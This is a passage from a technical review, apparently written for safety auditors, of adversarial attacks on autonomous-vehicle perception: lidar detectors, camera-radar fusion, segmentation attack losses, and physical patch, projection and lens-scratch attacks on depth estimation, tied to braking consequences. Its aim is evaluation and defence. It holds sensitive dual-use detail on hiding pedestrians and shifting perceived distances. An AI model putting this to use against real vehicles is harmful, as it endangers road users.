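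These scores look too good, and some are higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The OSFD-trained model scored 73.5 on unaltered images and 73.9 on images attacked by CAA with ε = 10. The EBAD-trained model scored 68.7 on unaltered images and 70.0 on EBAD images with ε = 10. An attack on the current weights should not improve a detector's score, since it could always leave the image unchanged. Most likely, the test reused attacked images computed on the original, undefended weights.

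If so, the results show that a detector can learn to resist particular attacks computed on its earlier weights, but not how well it would resist an attacker who has the new weights. A supplier who presents such a table should recompute the attacks on the hardened model, and the auditor should check that no score under attack exceeds the clean score.

### Lidar detectors

Lidar detectors work on a point cloud, a list of 3D positions at which laser pulses hit something. They sort the points into small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars) before a network detects objects. An attacker adds, moves or removes points instead of altering pixel values.

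In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested five adversarial attacks on four detectors, using two driving datasets. Four of the attacks used the model's internals to optimise the change to the input. The fifth, a black-box attack, searched for a good change with a genetic algorithm. The table gives the relative fall in average precision for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives.

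| Detector | Cells | Add points | Move points | Remove points | Distort features | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 21.9% | 85.8% | 31.7% | 41.9% | 0.9% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 31.8% | 81.5% | 34.8% | 30.1% | 2.6% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 54.8% | 38.9% | 41.1% | 19.4% | 0.4% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 36.5% | 23.9% | 17.7% | 26.1% | 1.0% |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that pillar detectors are more robust than voxel detectors. This holds for attacks that move points, presumably because a small shift often leaves a point in the same column, but not for attacks that add points. Added points reduced PointPillars' precision on cars by 85.4%, while the two voxel detectors lost less than 8%. PointPillars also had a clean mAP of only 35.9, about half of FocalFormer3D's. An auditor who used only one of these attacks would have ranked the detectors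 wrongly, whichever attack they chose.

Attacks that moved lidar points affected detections within 20 metres, where the lidar records the most points, as much as distant ones. They also caused errors in the estimated orientation of objects that the detectors still found. These errors have little effect on mAP but could mislead a forecast of where a cyclist is heading.

The black-box column does not justify the paper's claim that the models are robust to black-box attacks. It shows only that one method failed, and the study reports no transfer attacks between detectors. The white-box columns are also limited because they assume an attacker who can edit the point cloud. An attacker at the roadside would have to produce the same points with real objects or lasers.

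### Camera and radar together

A second sensor should make an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool both sensors or the system has to rely on the wrong one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar, two for 3D detection and three for depth, by altering the data from one sensor at a time on nuScenes.

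The study altered the camera data in eight ways, using kinds of blur and a lens distortion, and the radar data in three, using wrong distances, extra points and missing points. Despite the paper's title, it didn't optimise any of these alterations against a model. An attacker could cause some of them, for instance by disturbing a camera's stabiliser with sound, but the results are the same kind of evidence as tests of dirt and sensor faults, and they don't show a worst case.

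Strong Gaussian blur lowered the mAP of CRN, the better of the two detectors, from 0.473 to 0.353, and that of RADIANT from 0.363 to 0.272. Depth models suffered more. Even the mildest vertical motion blur raised one model's average error from 2.0 to 7.2 metres. Radar faults did much less harm to detection: with 70% of the radar points missing, CRN's mAP fell only from 0.575 to 0.559. (Its clean score differs between the camera and radar tests, so only changes within each test are comparable.)

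The camera figures probably understate the problem because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, and nuScenes vehicles carry six cameras. Under most kinds of blur, RADIANT's score levelled off at about 0.271 and CRN's at about 0.353 as the blur grew stronger. At that point, the front camera seems to contribute nothing, and the other five seem to supply the whole score. An auditor interested in the road ahead should score only the objects in the front camera's view.

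Zhou and colleagues attribute the radar result to the way these models filter radar points and treat them as a supplement to the image. If incorrect radar data hardly affects the output, correct radar data may not help much when the camera is wrong. An auditor could test this by computing a camera perturbation with gradients through the complete fusion model, leaving the radar data intact, and comparing the result with the same model's score when it receives no radar data.

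## Attacks on semantic segmentation

To hide a pedestrian from a detector, an attacker has to suppress the boxes around that pedestrian, but a segmentation model labels every pixel, about 2.1 million of them in a full Cityscapes image. To make the whole output wrong, the attacker has to flip all those labels with a single change to the image. Each label depends on a wide area of the input, and these areas overlap, so the attacker can't choose the change for each label separately. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) notes that the gradient that flips one pixel's label may point in the opposite direction to the gradient that flips another's.

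Cross-entropy averaged over all pixels, the obvious loss for PGD, can rise without a single new error, and its gradient favours pixels that are already mislabelled. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability p of 0.9 at one pixel, which it labels correctly, and 0.01 at another, which it mislabels. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 at the first pixel and 0.99 at the second. The mislabelled pixel therefore has about ten times as much influence on the next step. Multiplying each gradient by p changes the sizes to 0.09 and 0.0099, so the correctly labelled pixel, which the attack still has to change, now has about nine times as much influence.

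In segmentation, this flaw can make PGD stall while many pixels are still labeled correctly. It matters little for a classifier, because the attack has succeeded once the image's single label changes.

### How early tests overstated robustness

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) compared eight network architectures in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. At a budget of 8 grey levels, their iterative attacks took only 10 steps of one level each. The strongest of these reduced DeepLab v2 to 15.5% of its IoU on unperturbed Pascal VOC images, and a version that processes the image at three sizes to 21.5%. Perturbations computed at half resolution did no damage to the full-resolution network. Arnab and colleagues concluded that some models were preferable for safety-critical uses "due to their inherent robustness".

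Matyasko and colleagues blame early studies like that of Arnab and colleagues for the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. In that study, one-step attacks on Cityscapes seemed to beat iterative ones at large perturbation budgets, which is one of the usual warning signs of a weak attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the iterative attack aimed for the least likely class, which is a harder goal. Arnab and colleagues did avoid the common mistake of testing a defense only against attacks that ignore it. JPEG compression and blurring seemed to protect the network, but most of the protection disappeared once they included these steps in the attack.

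Longer attacks gave different results. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained a PSPNet, a common segmentation network, on Cityscapes images attacked with three PGD steps. They then attacked the network using ordinary PGD with averaged cross-entropy and a budget of 8/255.

| PGD steps | None | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.3 | 9.29 | 3.95 |

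A tester who stopped the attack after 10 steps would have reported seven times the mIoU that remained after 100. An undefended PSPNet fell to an mIoU of 0.96 in 10 steps, so stopping early mainly overstates the robustness of hardened models, which suppliers are most likely to present as robust.

### Losses that focus on the remaining pixels

Gu and colleagues' SegPGD separates the pixels that are still correct from those that are already wrong. For N pixels with losses Lᵢ, it raises

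(1/N) [(1 − λ) Σ Lᵢ over correct pixels + λ Σ Lᵢ over wrong pixels], with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0, so only correct pixels count. By the last step λ is almost ½, which treats all pixels nearly alike. Keeping λ at 0 throughout, as Xie and colleagues' DAG in effect does, works less well because pixels that the attack ignores can return to their correct labels. But the schedule gives up its advantage early. In a 100-step run, if the two example pixels kept their probabilities, the mislabelled one would have the larger influence again from step 20.

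Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split between right and wrong, because a pixel's weight jumps whenever its label flips, and the direction of the attack can then fluctuate. They replace the split with a smooth weight:

Σ cos(pᵢ, yᵢ) · Lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the vector of predicted probabilities at pixel i, and yᵢ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The cosine is close to 1 when the model is confidently right and close to 0 when it is confidently wrong. After 100 steps at about 8/255, the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 network on Pascal VOC was 6.79 under PGD, 2.69 under SegPGD and almost 0 under CosPGD. In one example, PGD and SegPGD relabelled most of the image as a class that was already present, so that class's own region stayed correct, but CosPGD changed that region too.

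Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, propose three other losses. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the correct answer y:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(y ‖ m), with m = (p + y) / 2

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Unlike cross-entropy, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence has an upper limit, and its gradient approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. Masked cross-entropy leaves out of the sum every pixel the model already misclassifies, so some of those pixels may become correctly classified again.

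The third loss, balanced masked cross-entropy, also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. Croce and colleagues derive this from the definition of IoU:

TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of a class's pixels that the model labels correctly. Its average over classes is an upper bound on mIoU, and an attack can lower that average one image at a time. If road covers 30 times as many training pixels as pedestrians, one pedestrian pixel counts as much as 30 road pixels in this average.

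TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues published in May 2026, makes the weighting adjustable through a number q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

For each pixel, p is again the probability of the correct class. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q), so q = 0 gives the weighting by p from the two-pixel example, and q = 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy. A pixel has the most influence when p = (1 − q)/(2 − q). The attack raises q steadily from −2 to 1. It therefore focuses first on pixels with p around 0.75, reaches those around 0.5 two thirds of the way through, and ends with ordinary cross-entropy.

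The table shows each loss applied to the two example pixels. Only the ratio within a row matters, because a signed step ignores the overall size of the gradient. The CosPGD row is for two classes, with the weight held fixed during the step.

| Loss | Still correct (p = 0.9) | Already wrong (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.1 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.051 | 0.49 |
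| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0 |
| TsallisPGD, q = −2 | 0.073 | 0.000001 |
| TsallisPGD, q = 0 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

### SEA: three losses and a shrinking budget

Croce and colleagues combine their three losses in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which runs Auto-PGD once for each loss, for 300 steps. The first 90 steps use twice the permitted budget, the next 90 use one and a half times, and the last 120 use the actual budget. The attack projects the image back each time the budget shrinks. In almost every case they tried, this worked better than 300 steps at a constant budget or three restarts of 100 steps, so the usual advice to add restarts may not be the best use of computing time here.

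SEA then keeps the most damaging run for each image. For mIoU, which depends on all the images together, Croce and colleagues start with the single attack that gives the lowest score. They then go through the images in random order and switch an image to another attack whenever that lowers mIoU. Five to ten rounds are usually enough.

SEA contains no black-box attack, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate robustness if a defence masks gradients. An auditor should therefore add a transfer attack or a random search.

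### The 2026 comparison

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses on seven models at three budgets each, for 21 settings in total. They ran each loss for 300 Auto-PGD steps with the shrinking budget. The table gives each loss's average rank by mIoU (1 is strongest) and the mIoU left after the attack in two of the settings.

| Loss | Average rank | Ordinary Cityscapes model, 0.25/255 | Hardened Pascal VOC model, 12/255 |
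|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 68.6 | 75.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 5.86 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.86 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| SegPGD | 3.52 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.76 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| CosPGD | 2.57 | 5.8 | 12.6 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.57 | 5.6 | 9.7 |

TsallisPGD also had the best average rank for pixel accuracy, 1.38 against 2.43 for masked cross-entropy. These ranks probably overstate its lead slightly, because Matyasko and colleagues chose its schedule from six candidates using three of the seven models, though on separate images.

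The choice of loss matters most when the budget is large enough to lower mIoU substantially but too small to bring it near zero. On the hardened Pascal VOC model, all six losses left an mIoU between 64.7 and 65.8 at 4/255, but the results at 12/255 ranged from 9.7 to 23.2. On the ordinary Cityscapes model, even cross-entropy left an mIoU of 1.0 at 1/255. That result is more useful for an audit than the one at 0.25/255, because rounding to whole grey levels would erase such a small change.

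The optimiser matters as well. Croce and colleagues had measured an mIoU of 26.4 under CosPGD on the same hardened model at 12/255, more than twice the 12.6 in the table. The difference presumably comes from Auto-PGD and the shrinking budget, which Matyasko and colleagues used with every loss.

However, no single loss is enough. SEA left that model with an mIoU of only 5.5, although it used three times as many steps as TsallisPGD. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on 22 hardened models at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. On one hardened Cityscapes model, the strongest single attack used plain cross-entropy with a different optimiser, Adam, and beat all four losses from an earlier version of SEA. An auditor should therefore keep a well-tuned cross-entropy run in the set of attacks.

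Halmosi and colleagues also found that models trained on half clean and half attacked images had almost no robustness. The mIoU of one such PSPNet on Cityscapes fell from 63.9 to 0.01 under attack. Another PSPNet, trained only on attacked images, scored 20.3 under attack but 31.2 on clean images, less than half the ordinary model's clean score. A supplier who claims that a street-scene model is robust should have to show its mIoU on both clean and attacked images.

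### What mIoU hides on the road

Suppose a test set shows one pedestrian at 10 metres, who fills about 34,000 pixels, and ten at 40 metres, who fill about 2,100 each. An attack makes the model label all ten distant pedestrians as road and leaves everything else correct. The IoU for pedestrians falls from 100% to about 62%, but the mean over 19 classes (mIoU) falls only to about 98%, even though the model misses ten of the eleven pedestrians.

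Halmosi and colleagues saw a similar effect in hardened models. They recommend also computing IoU separately for each image before averaging:

image-wise mIoU = (1 / NC) Σ TP / (TP + FP + FN), summed over N images and C classes

On Pascal VOC, attacks lowered one hardened model's ordinary mIoU from 72.1 to 32.8 and its image-wise mIoU further, from 74.1 to 13.2. The attacks removed small objects, such as distant birds, from the model's predictions, while large objects were still partly segmented.

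Averaging IoU over images helps less with street scenes. A Pascal VOC photograph often shows a single object, but a street image can show one near pedestrian and several distant ones, and the near one dominates that image's IoU. On Cityscapes, the hardened PSPNet trained only on attacked images scored slightly higher when IoU was averaged over images (22.7) than when it was calculated the ordinary way (20.3). The auditor therefore has to count individual pedestrians.

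### Testing one class or one region

A class-specific attack can remove pedestrians and leave the rest of the output alone. Metzen and colleagues build the desired output from the model's own prediction. Every pedestrian pixel takes the label of the nearest pixel that isn't a pedestrian, and all other pixels keep their labels. The attack then lowers

(1/N) [ω Σ Lᵢ over pedestrian pixels + (1 − ω) Σ Lᵢ over other pixels]

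where Lᵢ is the cross-entropy for the desired label. With ω = 1, the attack only removes pedestrians and may damage the rest of the scene. A lower ω makes it preserve more of the background.

Cross-entropy works better in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one. The gradient on the desired label's score is 1 minus that label's probability, so pixels that have not yet flipped to that label have the most influence. Flipped pixels still have some influence, which Metzen and colleagues remove by setting a pixel's loss to zero once the desired label's probability exceeds 0.75.

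*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes an attack that hid over 85% of the pixels showing people in Cityscapes images and preserved over 97% of the background, while changing pixel values by at most about 10 grey levels. The attack still worked when it could change only the pixels showing people, but it needed larger changes. This version is closer to patterned clothing, but it is still a digital test. The network design dates from 2015, so an auditor would want to repeat the test with current models.

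Attackers can also invent or move objects. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, designed attacks that blend an object into its surroundings, insert false labels or displace an object, while preserving the other labels. They report relatively high success rates on Cityscapes and two other driving datasets. An auditor could turn these aims into tests like the following, with limits taken from the vehicle's requirements:

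| Hazard | Region to attack | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | One pedestrian's pixels | The model labels 90% of them as road |
| Phantom obstacle | The lane ahead, within braking distance | A car-sized area of road becomes "car" |
| Wrong drivable area | The pavement beside the lane | A strip wide enough for a wheel becomes "road" |
| Displaced vehicle | A car in the next lane and the road beside it | The "car" area extends into the vehicle's own lane |

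The auditor should take the pedestrians that the model labels correctly without an attack and report the share lost under attack at each distance. Cityscapes allows this count because it labels each person separately. A quicker check is the list of "lost classes" in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, which records the classes that disappear from the output under attack. The list can show that the model misses every pedestrian, but a single remaining patch of pedestrian pixels keeps the class off it.

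### Patches against segmentation

A patch on a billboard has to change labels elsewhere in the image, since mislabelling the billboard itself rarely affects driving. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested such patches for automated driving. They optimised a billboard for a specific scene and used the driving simulator CARLA to make the tests more realistic, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022). *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that patches optimised with expectation over transformation were more robust than ordinary ones, both in CARLA and in real-world tests. However, the patches did not corrupt segmentation models as easily as patches had corrupted classifiers and detectors. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the attack was also much weaker in the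 real world.

These results are somewhat reassuring about billboards designed to ruin the whole output. They are weaker evidence about a patch designed to erase one pedestrian, because such a patch could succeed while hardly changing accuracy over the whole image. A patch can also, in principle, change labels far from it. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) describes IPatch, an attack that does this.

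An attacker can also attach the patch to the object. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch that was optimised in simulation, printed and stuck on a real cylinder, which the model then segmented as a cube. The 100 photographs in the experiment covered ten arrangements of simple shapes, so they show that a printed patch can work from several angles, but not that it would work on a street.

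Later work focuses more directly on driving. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises the patch as a manhole cover and attacks segmentation and depth estimation together, though the driving tests were simulated. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines whether patches transfer between the real-time models that vehicles need, which matters when the attacker doesn't have the target model's weights.

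In a patch test, the auditor should exclude the patch's own pixels from the score and compare the result with the result for a harmless poster of the same size in the same place. Otherwise, the score may include labels that changed only because the patch covered part of the scene.

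## Attacks on depth estimation

A depth model can place a pedestrian several metres too far away even when a segmentation model labels every pixel of that pedestrian correctly. Tesla already uses monocular (single-image) depth estimation in production cars, according to *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025).

### How a network infers distance from one image

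Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels sits 1.5 metres above a flat road. At a distance of 10 metres, a car 1.5 metres high is 300 pixels tall in the image, and its tyres touch the road 300 pixels below the horizon. At 20 metres, both figures are 150 pixels. The car's size and position in the image therefore both indicate its distance, provided the car is a normal size and the road is level.

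A depth network learns depth cues from its training images, and some of these have less to do with geometry than others. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) argues that relying on colour, vertical position and shadows makes the networks easy to attack. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) gave a network upside-down street scenes. It still placed the bottom of the image, now sky, close to the camera, and the road and cars at the top far away.

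The cues a model uses to estimate an object's distance can also lie outside the object. In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed which pixels most affect the predicted distance. For a road sign, these were the pavement and the trees on the horizon. For a car, they were the road and a building beside it. These are only two scenes, but they suggest that an attacker could change an object's predicted distance without touching the object.

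### Objectives for a continuous output

Write D(x) for the depth map that the network predicts for image x. Wong and colleagues first construct the depth map T that the attacker wants:

| Aim | Desired depth map T |
|---|---|
| Push the whole scene | (1 + α) · D(x) everywhere |
| Push one object | (1 + α) · D(x) on the object's pixels, D(x) elsewhere |
| Merge an object into the background | On the object's pixels, values interpolated from the depths along its outline, and D(x) elsewhere |

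With α = 0.1, everything in the chosen region should appear 10% farther away, and with α = −0.1, 10% closer. The attack then takes 500 gradient steps to lower

Σ |D(x + δ) − T| / T, summed over all pixels,

and clips every change to the budget. They also tried DAG, the attack that Xie and colleagues designed for class scores, but it overshot. Class probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the right class helps the wrong one. A distance has no such limit, and a term that pushes the prediction away from its original value keeps pushing after it has passed the target.

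An attacker who doesn't need an exact distance can raise or lower the average estimated depth over the object. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls these far and near attacks. π-Jack instead maximises the absolute change in depth, so the object may appear closer or farther. That is a poor objective for testing late braking, which only a far attack or a merging attack can cause.

Merging needs its own failure condition because the average error over a merged pedestrian can be moderate even when the depth map no longer shows a person standing on the road. The depth at the pedestrian's feet may still be correct, which lowers the average, because the road next to them is at the same distance.

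### Small changes to every pixel

Wong and colleagues attacked several networks, mainly Monodepth2, on 200 street scenes from KITTI. By changing each pixel value by at most 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about five grey levels, they moved the whole predicted scene 10% closer or farther and missed the target by less than about 0.5%. Shifts of 30%, or 6 metres for a car 20 metres ahead, also worked with little error. With a tenth of the pixel change, about half a grey level, they still brought the scene to within about 3% of the 10% target, but rounding could undo such small changes.

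Moving one category was harder. For a target shift of 10%, the error was about 1% for vehicles but about 6% for people. If the attack had no effect, the error on the "farther" target would be 9%, since 0.1/1.1 = 0.09. If the 6% is all undershoot, people moved only about a third of the way. An auditor who tests depth attacks only on cars would therefore learn little about pedestrians, and vice versa.

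The merging attack removed whole cyclists and pedestrians from the depth map. When Wong and colleagues changed only the person's pixels, some people still vanished completely, while others lost only their outer parts. Changing only the rest of the image also erased parts of a person.

Wong and colleagues wrote that these perturbations could not cause harm outside academia, because each took about 12 seconds to compute for a single frame and did not transfer to other networks. A perturbation optimised for two networks together fooled both, but that required access to both. Their conclusion is fair for perturbations tailored to one frame, although it doesn't cover a pattern or an object that stays in the scene while the car approaches.

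### Physical attacks on single-image depth

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) used printed patterns to cause depth errors in real scenes, but only around the patch. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) extended the effect to a whole car, using a patch that covers one ninth of the car's rear and looks like rust or dirt. The attack optimises the patch's pattern and position together, and uses expectation over transformation so that the patch works at different sizes and brightness levels.

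The choice of loss had the largest effect on the depth error. In 100 KITTI scenes with the car 7 metres ahead, a loss that covered only the patch gave a mean error of 8.5 metres on Monodepth2. A loss over the whole car raised this to 15.0 metres, and optimising the position as well raised it to 16.8. Across three networks, the errors ranged from 6.3 to 16.8 metres for cars and from 10.2 to 14.1 metres for pedestrians.

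Cheng and colleagues then drove three routes with a real vehicle as the target. The patch raised the mean error from 0.64 to 7.77 metres. A 3D detector using the depth map found the car in 5% of frames, compared with 91% without the patch. This is strong evidence because it comes from continuous video in changing light, but all three networks date from 2021 or earlier and the attacker had full access to them. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) covers the entire vehicle with a texture instead, and reports errors of over 10 metres in tests with printed textures on model vehicles.

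*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvRM, a 2024 patch that lies on the road, looks like a road marking and exploits how heavily depth networks rely on the road surface. The attacker needs access to the road but not to the car or person whose estimated distance changes, so a patch test that covers only the target object would miss this attack.

π-Jack needs no printed pattern. Zheng and colleagues place an ordinary object, such as a flag, a pole or a clump of grass, on the pavement or verge, and search for the position and angle that most change the target's predicted distance. In one example, a ladder made a distant tree seem almost as close as the ladder. The mean error over 500 KITTI scenes with digitally inserted objects was 14.75 metres. The median was 19.7 metres for trees but 11.2 for vehicles, and the vehicle figure is more relevant to braking.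 The effect also faded from around 20 metres to about 3 when the inserted object stood 40 metres from the camera. He and colleagues cite a shift of about 10.1 metres from π-Jack's physical experiments, so the attack does not depend on the digital insertion.

Projected light is harder to use in an attack on the road. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected candidate patterns onto an object, photographed each one and kept those that made the object recede into the wall behind it in the depth estimate. With Depth Anything v2, a much newer network than Cheng and colleagues tested, all but the object's edges disappeared from the estimate. But the object was a locker in a 1:12 scale model of a room, the light was plainly visible, and 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns would take about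 54,000 photographs. Patterns optimised in simulation lost much of their effect with the real projector. The experiment shows that a recent network is vulnerable, but it doesn't show that someone could exploit this in traffic.

He and colleagues (June 2026) scratch the camera's protective cover. The scratches have little effect until a bright, compact light hits them, such as a headlight or sunlight reflected off a car body. The scratches then produce a streak across the image near the vehicle the light came from. In simulated attacks on recorded drives, two optimised scratches made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Random scratches shifted the average by at most 8%, so ordinary wear seems to be a smaller but not negligible problem.

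A scratch has to work on vehicles the attacker has never seen. On new scenes with similar viewing angles and distances, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the network, time of day and direction. In physical tests, an SUV drove towards two cameras, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean one. Their distance predictions differed by up to about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night, and the effect was strongest when the SUV was 15 to 30 metres away. In the strongest case, the scratch moved the prediction from roughly 20 to 26 metres. With the SUV's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average prediction by less than 2%, which is good evidence that the streak of light causes the shift. He and colleagues had no measured distances, so these figures compare the two cameras' predictions with each other, not with the true distance.

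These attacks make very different demands on the attacker:

| Attack | Physical access | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a car (Cheng and colleagues) | The rear of the car ahead | Weights |
| Roadside object (Zheng and colleagues) | Pavement or verge | Depth maps returned for submitted images, camera parameters |
| Projected light (Kusakabe and colleagues) | A projector aimed at the object during the attack | Depth maps for tens of thousands of photographs |
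| Scratched cover (He and colleagues) | The victim's camera, once | Outputs of a substitute model, approximate camera parameters |

An attacker targeting random traffic would most plausibly use the patch or the roadside object, since both affect any suitable car that passes and need no one present. The scratch affects only one vehicle, but it lasts until someone replaces the cover. An auditor can test its effect at little expense by driving towards headlights with a worn cover, and an operator should want to know how wear affects the system anyway.

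### Stereo depth and why early patches failed

A stereo system has two cameras side by side. For each point in one image, it looks for the matching point in the other. The horizontal shift between the two points, called the disparity d, gives the distance:

z = f · b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and b the distance between the cameras. With f = 2,000 and b = 0.3 metres, an object at 20 metres has a disparity of 30 pixels. If an attack lowers the disparity to 23, the object moves to 26 metres. At 60 metres the disparity is only 10, and the same error of seven pixels moves the object to 200 metres.

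Early attacks on stereo depth estimation changed the left and right images separately. A printed patch can't do this, because both cameras photograph the same print and the two views still match. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, optimised patches under this restriction on nine stereo networks. The patches mostly worked on the network used to compute them but rarely on the others. The attacks targeted four stages of the matching process. Depending on the stage, the patch caused errors in less than a tenth of its area for 85% to 100% of the 72 pairs of source and target networks. Momentum and ensembles of substitute models gave no meaningful improvement.

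Their alternative, PatchHunter, searches about 44,000 combinations of simple features such as shape, colour, texture and holes instead of optimising pixels, and it uses only the network's outputs. The successful patterns mostly had repeated blocks, many holes and sharp edges. Repetition creates false matches. If a pattern repeats every 10 pixels, a true disparity of 30 looks much like one of 20, which would put the object from the example at 30 metres instead of 20. The networks correct false matches by assuming that neighbouring points have similar distances, and holes break that assumption. With PatchHunter, more than half of the patch had the wrong disparity in 60% of the pairs.

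Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that repetition alone isn't enough to distort the depth estimate. A plain repeated pattern 7 metres away was predicted to be at 7.1 metres, but adding a grid of gaps between the repeated elements raised the prediction to 14.1 metres. Their full attack optimises the elements and gaps together to make the patch look infinitely far away. Both papers appeared in June 2025, and their agreement on repetition with gaps makes the finding more credible.

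The physical evidence is weaker than the digital evidence. Liu and colleagues drove a small unmanned vehicle towards a printed patch of 0.82 × 1.2 metres and measured the share of wrong pixels within it:

| Distance to the patch | 2–4 m | 4–6 m | 6–8 m | 8–10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchHunter | 91% | 67% | 37% | 22% |
| Patch optimised with gradients | 44% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

PatchHunter is clearly better, but its effect falls quickly with distance. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. At 3 metres, a 5% error is only about 15 centimetres, so the error may not be dangerous even when 91% of pixels are wrong. Xing and colleagues also fooled a commercial stereo camera, the Intel RealSense D435i, but they show only depth images and do not report the errors in metres. Their other physical tests used photographs taken one after the other with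 a phone, and the errors were smaller than in the digital tests.

*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers the whole object with a texture that merges it into the background, and reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full driving system. A scratch on one camera can exploit a difference between the two views, which a patch can't. When He and colleagues scratched the cover of one camera in a commercial stereo pair, the system estimated that a surface 21 metres away was only about 2 metres away. This was a single experiment, but it is a reason not to treat a second camera as a defence against tampering with the first.

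Training a network on such patterns protects it less against new patterns than against the old ones. Liu and colleagues trained three networks on patches with holes and repeated blocks, which reduced the share of wrong pixels under the old patterns to 5% or less. A new search still found patterns that caused errors in 29% to 34% of the patch. The auditor should therefore repeat the search on the retrained network, as with hardened detectors.

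### From metres to braking

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second. If a depth model places an obstacle 6 metres too far away, the car starts braking 6 / 13.9 = 0.43 seconds too late. Suppose the system needs 0.5 seconds to respond, brakes at 8 m/s² and plans to stop 2 metres before the obstacle.

| Speed | Distance at which the system must react | Delay caused by a 6-metre error |
|---|---|---|
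| 30 km/h | 10.5 m | 0.72 s |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 0.43 s |
| 100 km/h | 64 m | 0.22 s |

The delay is shorter at higher speeds, but the impact speed is the same in all three cases. The car uses up its 2-metre margin and needs another 4 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 4) = 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h. This assumes that the error lasts until braking begins and that no radar or lidar corrects it.

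An average over the whole image would hide this error, as in the earlier example of a car filling 1% of the pixels. Averaging signed errors over objects can also mislead, because errors of +6 and −6 metres cancel out.

The auditor should score each object separately. A suitable measure is the median predicted distance over the object's pixels minus its measured distance, with the sign kept. Several physical studies instead compared against the model's prediction without the attack, which isolates the effect of the attack but ignores errors the model already makes. An object that has merged into the background should count as missed, whatever its median error.

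Auditors also need to separate results by distance, in bands that match the speeds in the operational design domain. Cheng and colleagues chose 7 metres for their main test because it is the braking distance at 25 mph (40 km/h), but a system that takes half a second to respond would need almost 6 metres more. PatchHunter's road tests ended at 10 metres, where a car at 50 km/h should already be braking hard. The scratch was most effective between 15 and 30 metres, which includes the decisive distance at 50 km/h. None of these physical results show what happens at 64 metres, so an auditor of a motorway function would have to run new tests.

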